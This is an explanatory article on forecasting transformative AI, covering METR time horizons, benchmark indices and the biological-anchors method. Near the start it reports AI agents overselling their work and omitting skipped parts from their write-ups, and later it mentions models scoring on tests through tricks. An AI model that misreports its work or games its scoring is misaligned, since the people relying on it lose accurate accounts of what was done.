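# Forecasting transformative AI and judging what AI systems can do now

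## How good AI is now and how good it will become

Forecasting transformative AI means estimating when artificial intelligence will change the economy or science about as much as the industrial revolution did. Judging present AI systems means assessing how well today's models do the jobs people give them. Forecasters look years or decades ahead, using trends in test scores, surveys of researchers and economic history. Judgements of present systems are based on tests, trials and the experience of people who use the models at work. Some evidence serves both purposes, and people often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

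In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an essay called *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It is about AI agents, which are AI models that take many steps with tools, such as running code, to finish a task. He complained that agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He had given Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, and told it to be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its write-up.

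Greenblatt's other essay, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, describes two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. With an hour or two of written guidance from Greenblatt and some nudging, AI agents appeared to complete 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though he called the code quality low. In the same essay, he nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. Later in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put that milestone at about 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job at about 2033.

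Greenblatt's complaint about careless code doesn't contradict his forecast of an economic upheaval within ten years, because the complaint concerns early 2026 and the forecast concerns the early 2030s. They would conflict only if careless work improved slowly and the upheaval needed careful work. He thought it about 70% likely that within a year the sloppiness and overselling would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using agents. He changed his forecast because agents had done better than he expected on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such tasks an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its program against them, so a single bad decision rarely ruins the whole program. As evidence on the other side, he cited agents' poor judgement in many domains, which is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry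 out tasks.

### What the words mean

Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the central term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves a lot to taste, he added a more detailed test, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

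- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons might be.

AI does not have to match people at everything to count as transformative. A system with serious weaknesses would still qualify if it were strong in the right areas, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses.

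Other forecasters define transformative AI differently. In a later essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky focused on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims went wrong. Greenblatt uses still other milestones. Forecasts are therefore hard to compare by year alone, since two people may both name 2033 for different events, or name different years only because their definitions differ.

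A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Ord's has a median of 2038, so he thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it, but the median alone leaves out how uncertain he is. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which means he sees a 10% chance that the milestone arrives within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

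A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. Output quality is how good a piece of AI work is for the person who has to use it. A model can score well on a benchmark and still produce poor output. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, illustrates the difference with 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes, because of thin testing, untidy formatting or generally poor quality. The distinction still applies, although those agents are long out of date.

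### Level, rate and threshold

Suppose two people are saving for a £30,000 deposit on a flat. Anna has £5,000 and adds £1,000 a month. Ben has £20,000 and adds £100 a month. Anna gets there in 25 months and Ben in 100, though anyone who looked only at their bank balances would expect Ben to get there first.

A trend forecast of AI has three inputs: the current level of performance, the rate of improvement, and the threshold that counts as the milestone. These correspond to the balance, the monthly saving, and the target deposit in a savings forecast. Calling an agent's code careless describes only the level. Forecasting when AI could transform an economy also requires estimates of how fast the code is improving and how careful it would have to be.

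The current level still matters, but how much it matters depends on the rate of improvement. If Anna and Ben each find that they have £2,000 less than they thought, Anna is delayed by two months and Ben by twenty. Similarly, even a lot of bad news about how good AI is now need barely change the forecast of someone who thinks it is improving quickly, but the same news should greatly change the forecast of someone who thinks it is improving slowly. The threshold can matter more than either the level or the rate. If the seller wants £60,000, Anna needs 55 months and Ben needs more than 33 years.

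A bank balance is simpler than AI ability because it is a single number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because the systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at others that look easier. A closer comparison would give Anna several accounts that fill at different speeds, with a seller who requires a minimum balance in each. Greenblatt's essays describe something like this, with AI improving quickly at checkable software work and slowly at judgement. If the milestone needs both, its date depends on how long judgement takes to reach the required level.

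### Four combinations of views

People disagree about whether current AI systems are good or poor, and about whether transformative AI will arrive within about ten years, or later or never. Some people hold each of the four combinations of these views.

- Poor now, transformation soon: Greenblatt, at least where the work is hard to check.
- Good now, transformation soon: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in early 2025, as Forethought records, that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and whose company has described its models in terms that Greenblatt finds much too favourable.
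- Good now, transformation late or never: the economist Tyler Cowen, who hailed OpenAI's o3 model as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities), according to his critic Marcus, in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, but who guesses in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that AI will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth.
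- Poor now, transformation late or never: Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, who in October 2025 called the industry's agents "slop" and put AGI at least a decade away, as Fortune (2025) reported, and who told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI would blend into ordinary 2% growth when it came.

Cowen and Amodei disagree least about how capable AI is. Cowen writes that none of his views rest on pessimism about what the models can do. He doubts that even very capable models can raise the growth of a whole economy by much. At 2% growth an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 2.5% in about 28. Cowen thinks a few decades of such growth would leave the world very different, so whether his forecast for transformative AI is "late" or "never" depends on how the term is defined. *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that new technologies take decades to spread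 and points out that growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3% a year. Fast growth may therefore be the wrong sign to look for.

Greenblatt and Karpathy are closer on dates than their places in the list suggest. Karpathy's "at least a decade" from October 2025 means 2035 or later, and Greenblatt expects AI that beats all humans on the job in about 2033. They differ more about what comes next, because Greenblatt expects automated research to produce a burst of further progress and Karpathy expects growth to carry on much as before. What people call a long timeline has also become shorter. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that people with long timelines used to see no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, whereas many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20.

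### Two mistaken inferences

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks many people don't separate how good AI is now from how good it will become, because they answer both questions from their feelings about AI. Piper's *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025) starts from a chart, based on work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, of three paths for economic output per person. Output reaches roughly ten times today's level by 2034 on one path, falls to zero because humanity is extinct on another, and stays near its existing trend on the third. Piper finds the chart almost comically unhelpful, but still more honest than the forecasts of people who hate AI and conclude that it will have no economic impact, or who like technology and conclude that it will make everyone richer without disruption.

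Piper checked predictions that people had made for 2025 and found that those based on mood had done badly. She calls dislike of AI reasonable, but complains that it leads people to assume AI "must either be incompetent or useless or both", when "these are separate questions".

That seems right as a description of one common error, but it does not show that any particular critic has made it. Someone who detests AI may still be right that a piece of code is bad, and many harsh judgements come from people who do not detest it. The engineer Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, writes that people who think language models can write decent code do not understand how code works. He also says that he is not against AI, adopted AI coding tools early and builds products with them. A rebuttal of his view would have to address the quality of the code.

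The poor quality of current AI work can also be a reasonable argument for a later date. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post, notes that models can do impressive engineering yet often produce slop when asked to do original research from start to finish. Researchers sometimes present that gap as evidence that an AI able to work as a research intern is further off. In the terms above, they are saying that the threshold includes research judgement, that its level is low, and that its rate of improvement is slow. All three claims could be true. The argument fails only when someone leaves out the claim about the rate and infers a later date from the low level alone.

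The opposite mistake is to expect rapid progress and conclude that AI must already be good. A manager who expects AI to match the accounts department in five years may start dismissing accountants today. Some evidence suggests that such cuts have not paid off. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reported a study by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared millions of job-satisfaction reviews with company accounts and layoff announcements, and concluded that layoffs in the name of AI cancel out the productivity gain firms hoped for.

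The two findings show that confidence in AI is a poor guide to what a firm will get from it this year. They are indirect evidence, though, because neither shows what the managers believed about the future of AI. Fortune's explanation is that layoffs turn employees against the technology, which could happen even with excellent models.

People who use the tools every day can misjudge them too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks. The models have changed a lot since then, but Greenblatt complained in 2026 that the apparent quality of AI output was improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work is hard to check. If he is right, people who look only briefly at recent output will still tend to overrate it.

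### Which decisions need which judgement

Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky explained that the decision relied on his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, without which he would have ranked the cause lower. The AI systems of 2016 were weak by present standards, but this didn't count against the decision because the funding was meant to produce benefits later.

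Career choices involve the same reasoning. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan, write and publish a book and for it to have a real effect on the world. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would probably have its effect first, and he thinks he was wrong to rule out writing one. The same calculation applies to a doctorate or a new research field.

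Lawmakers are less able to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting after the harm is done. Ord compares a government that plans only for the timeline it likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. A regulator who dismissed forecasts of transformative AI because this year's agents write careless code would make a similar mistake.

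A hospital deciding whether to let a model make diagnoses should test the current model on patients like its own. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have been more accurate than physicians in some simulated settings but, on evidence up to December 2025, lacked the reliability and consistency that real clinical work requires. A forecast of AI in 2033 may help the hospital decide whether to build a new records system, but it doesn't help predict whether this year's model will miss a tumour.

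Safety researchers need both to forecast AI progress and to judge what AI systems can do now. They choose problems partly based on how long they expect to have to solve them, and they decide whether to give an experiment to an agent based on how good the agent is now. Greenblatt expects that safety researchers will at some point have to quickly hand almost all of their work to AI systems. Whether that goes well will depend on how good those systems are at that point at work that people find hard to check, which is where he finds present agents weakest.

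## Forecasting from trends in measured performance

A trend forecast needs a measure of performance that can keep rising for years, which rules out a score on a single benchmark because it stops at 100%. METR publishes a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. A forecaster can take the present level from the horizon and the rate from its growth between models, but needs another source for the threshold.

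### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

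The model then attempts each of the same tasks six times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. A program scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its score through a trick instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

The next step is to fit a curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

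p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β.

On this curve, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 has a 67% chance of completing a 4-hour task, a 50% chance on an 8-hour task and a 33% chance on a 16-hour task. It has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. Its 99% horizon would be just under 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

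Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. It uses only models that were the best available when they came out. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon grows by the same factor every month, so its doubling time is constant.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

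The human times also come from people who are new to the task. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Unlike most paid work, the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

### What METR has found

METR published its first results in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and reached about an hour. METR estimated that, if the trend continued, AI would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

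In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the exercise with 228 tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on which models went into the line:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The version 1.1 figure for the whole period borrows the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again.

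Progress since 2023 looks faster under version 1.1 partly because the new tasks changed the estimates for the same models. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers them better overall.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours, based on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of 7 months.

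METR also tested models on tasks that are hard to score. Models had improved on these too, but were still much weaker at them than at code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

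The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time apply to tasks that a program can grade, which may be why both figures look so good. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best where success is easy to check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a recent speed-up on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Nobody has an equally well-founded horizon and doubling time for those tasks, so forecasters have to guess both when their forecasts depend on them.

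### From a trend to a date

Anna and Ben saved a fixed sum each month. A time horizon grows by a fixed multiple, so the question is how many doublings separate the present level from the threshold:

date = now + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Reaching it from 27 hours requires 74-fold growth, or 6.2 doublings. That would take about 22 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, reaching the threshold in September 2028, or about 43 months if it doubles every 7 months, reaching it in the middle of 2030.

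Now suppose that METR has overrated today's models fourfold, and their true horizon is a little under 7 hours. That adds two doublings. At 3.6 months each, the date moves by 7.2 months, from September 2028 to about the spring of 2029. Here are some other changes to the same forecast:

| Forecast | Months until the threshold |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, 2,000-hour threshold, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 |
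| Present horizon four times shorter | 30 |
| Threshold four times longer | 30 |
| Threshold of 80,000 hours, a forty-year career | 42 |
| Doubling time twice as long | 45 |
| Doubling time four times as long | 89 |

Errors in the doubling time change the forecast most because they lengthen every doubling between now and the threshold. A fourfold error in the doubling time adds more than five and a half years, while a fourfold error in the present level adds about seven months. The delay from an error in the doubling time also grows with the distance to the threshold, whereas the delay from an error in the level stays the same.

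Only the ratio between the level and the threshold matters in the formula, but people are much less sure of the threshold, because METR can test a model but nobody can test how long a horizon AI would need to transform an economy. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. If month-long software tasks are enough, the milestone should come about 9 months after November 2026. If AI must do the work of a whole career, it should come about three and a half years after November 2026. If the milestone needs abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as choosing a good research question, a longer horizon on these tasks won't be enough, however long it is.

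The formula can also be used to calculate how much a stricter reliability requirement delays the forecast date. The invented model above had a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cuts its present horizon to a quarter, so it delays the date by the same 7.2 months. Requiring 99% would delay it by about two years. This assumes that horizons at every level of reliability grow at the same rate. METR says that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same to hold at higher levels of reliability.

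In early 2026, some commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend, doubted this. They noticed that the 80% horizon had risen rapidly up to OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025, then returned to its earlier, slower growth from that higher level. The 50% horizon showed no such clear slowdown. One commenter suggested that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figures, and another replied that some METR staff thought so too. If the 80% horizon does grow more slowly, an employer who needs reliable work will wait longer than these calculations imply, and the extra wait grows with the distance to the threshold.

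The same reasoning applies to complaints that the tests are unrealistic. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, though it found that horizons were also growing exponentially in the other fields it has examined. If the horizon for some kind of work is ten times shorter, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or a year at the current pace. That delay is tolerable if the horizon grows as fast as it does for code. However, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with work inside AI companies and reports both a far lower level and slower growth.

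The formula does not include the causes of the horizon's growth. Forecasting with it means assuming that those causes will keep driving growth at the same pace, with no slowdown as money runs short and no speedup from AI that helps build its successors.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many ordinary benchmarks and, unlike METR's measure, doesn't depend on timing people. Most of these benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's method.

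The difficulty is that old and new models have rarely sat the same tests. But tests overlap. If GPT-4 took an easy test and a medium one, and GPT-5 took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links all three. Ho and colleagues gave every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 31%. GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 79%.

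A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, and set its slope to 1. The published index is a rescaled version of these numbers.

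Although the calculation does not use dates, the capability of the best models rises almost linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This yearly gain is roughly half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A unit of capability is hard to interpret by itself, so Ho and colleagues converted capability scores into METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models with published METR horizons and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation (R²) in the logarithm of the horizon. For single benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median share was 62%.

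That is a good result, but the check only tests whether two measures agree about existing models. Ho and colleagues picked the held-out models at random rather than by date, so the check doesn't show how well someone using the index in 2024 would have predicted 2025. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and they call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

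Converted to METR's measure, 0.55 units a year is a doubling about every 4 or 5 months. This agrees with METR's recent figures, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the conversion was derived from METR's data. The index's straight-line trend does not depend on that data.

A single number per model also hides what each model is relatively good and bad at. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code. They also suspect that the index overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Almost every model scores near zero on these, and it is hard to tell from such scores how far away success is.

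Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has that property.

This is a strong objection to statements such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last". It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, because hours of human work are meaningful whatever scale they are plotted on. The forecast does require the line to stay straight on the chosen scale, which past data can support but can't guarantee. The objection applies fully again when someone moves from "a horizon of 2,000 hours" to "AI able to transform science", since the horizon could climb steadily while usefulness jumps suddenly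 or stalls for a long time.

### Few long tasks and many guesses

METR's figures are least certain for the best models, which are the ones forecasters care about most. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

The horizon estimates are very uncertain because there are few long tasks. Version 1.1 gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. For its successor Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

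New tasks are the obvious remedy, and the November update included some, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. New tasks are needed every few doublings, and the cost rises as the tasks get longer.

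Still, these are errors in the level. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 12 times the bottom, but at 3.6 months per doubling, using one end rather than the other shifts a forecast by only 13 months.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from one or two people, or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

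It makes sense that the doubling time holds up. If METR overstates every task's length by half, every model's horizon rises by half and the line keeps its slope. Only errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task could change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. The measured times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the horizons of recent models would be too low.

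A 10% error in the doubling time moves the 2,000-hour date by about 2 months, but the choice of which years to extrapolate moves it much more. With version 1.1's figures, the 6.2 doublings take 18 months at the rate since 2024 and 40 months at the rate since 2019. Reanalyzing the timings can't settle which years to use, because that depends on whether recent progress has a lasting cause.

In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was the best model METR had measured, Cotra forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the faster recent trend might be the right one, she guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March she thought her guess was much too conservative. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, close to her original guess, although it had changed the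 tasks since January.

### Whether the growth will level off

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off. This pattern is usually modelled as a sigmoid, or S-curve, which steepens up to an inflection point and then flattens. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data fit such a curve. They used 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and the best-fitting sigmoid had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

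Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this gap is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it looks. They measured errors in minutes, so missing by 10% on a recent model with a horizon of nearly three hours counts far more than missing by 100% on an early version of GPT-4 with a horizon of a few minutes. They also fitted their curve to do well on that measure, while METR fitted its curve to logarithms. Ge and colleagues say that the two are not directly comparable.

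The specific curve has also proved wrong. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, and METR had given the best models released on either side of June 2025 horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A sigmoid with its inflection point there would level off at between three and four hours. Opus 4.6 passed that level within days of the paper, even at the low end of its wide uncertainty interval, and the figure is now 27 hours.

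Ge and colleagues suggested a second model, in which two technologies multiply each other's effect and each follows its own sigmoid. One is the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text. The other is reasoning, in which further training teaches the model to work through a problem before answering. They also proved that a product of any number of such technologies grows exponentially while all of them are still in their early phase. Growth slows a little as each one matures, and it stops once the last has matured. An observer who sees only the total could easily mistake a series of separate breakthroughs for a single law of steady growth.

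In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. But they argued that it would need new breakthroughs.

*METR Time Horizons* reaches a similar forecast by different reasoning. Its author attributes the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share, it can grow no faster than total computing power. The post therefore predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with horizons perhaps doubling every 7 months again. The author adds that even a temporary speedup matters a lot, because two years at the faster pace leave horizons about ten times longer than they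 would otherwise be.

METR rejects the sigmoid for now because it sees no slowing in the data. It points out that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the final height. A forecaster therefore can't use the data to locate a ceiling or to show that none exists. The November figure of 3.6 months is evidence against a ceiling close to present levels. It is much weaker evidence about whether the next six doublings will come as quickly as the last six, and the 2,000-hour forecast depends on all six.

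### Gaps in the public record

One way to judge whether the trend will last is to find out what drives it. If horizons grow because companies use more computing power for training, the trend should slow when spending does. Checking this requires both the training compute and the horizon of the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, searched public data up to 12 August 2026 and found both figures for only seven of 62 AI systems.

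All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Only closed models had METR horizons, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Seven systems had both, which is enough to fit a line but too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

Costa also compared the results of seven models on both versions of METR's test. If the versions differed only by a constant factor, the slope between them on a logarithmic scale would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the original tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing METR's original 165 days for models since 2023 by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR got from version 1.1. So most of that apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks.

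METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Any flaw that METR's tasks share would affect all 52, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements would be. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says that METR's openness about its limitations made the audit possible.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe only the 62 systems it selected. The slope is estimated from seven models, and its interval barely excludes 1. But METR itself reported the same shift between versions, and its published table shows how few of the long tasks had human times.

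The change of tasks makes it hard to tell whether progress slowed in 2026. Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on version 1.1. Growth from that to 27 hours about a year later means the horizon doubled roughly every 5 months. Measured from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the doubling time is nearly 8 months. Both are slower than METR's 3.6 months, and either could reflect a real slowdown, harder new tasks or noise in the starting figure. Researchers can separate these explanations only by using models tested on both sets of tasks, and Costa estimates that they would need about 31 such models to detect even a 10% difference in slope between two versions.

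## Other forecasting methods, and how forecasts have fared

Time-horizon forecasts start from tests of current models, so any flaw in the tests carries over into the forecast. Some forecasters have avoided this by using almost no data on how models perform. They work from the amount of computation in a human brain, how long people have been trying to build AI, or the history of economic growth. Others ask large numbers of people for their best guess.

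### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked in which year an AI developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She treated computation as the main limit on progress and used the brain as a guide to how much would be enough. Her calculation runs as follows:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Assume that a transformative model needs ten times as many, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones.
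2. Work out how much computation it would take to train a model of that size with the algorithms of 2020.
3. Assume that better algorithms halve this requirement every two to three years.
4. Assume that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that from 2025 the largest training budget doubles every two years until it reaches a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
5. For each year, calculate the probability that the largest budget would buy enough.

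The second step is the hardest. Cotra's formula is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback the model must learn from, and experiments with language models suggest that α is about 0.8. H is the number of seconds of experience needed for each piece of feedback. Feedback is immediate when a model learns to predict the next word, but it might take months when a model learns to run a research project. Cotra considered any value of H from one second to several years plausible, and raising H from a second to a year multiplies the total by about 30 million.

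She therefore used three ranges for H, and added three other comparisons with biology. Epoch AI gives these central estimates in a summary of her report:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
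| Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra gave the three brain-sized models 65% of the weight between them, the genome and evolution 10% each, and the single lifetime 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are too low. This gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

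This calculation uses judgements of the AI of 2020 in only a few places. Cotra thought that if a small amount of computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. So she gave no probability to anything below 10^23 operations, the amount used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and reduced probability to anything between that and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability from the single-lifetime estimate, 10% from the model with the quickest feedback, and less than 5% from each of the others. Her assumptions also implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

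People could have used the same spreadsheet regardless of how well they thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote.

### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on spending and the price of computation, although she didn't account for developers training their models for longer. Her big error was about algorithms, the input she said she had spent the least time on. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate is 200%, or a tripling of efficiency each year.

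Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match an old result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at a transformative model. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones, and the image task was easy.

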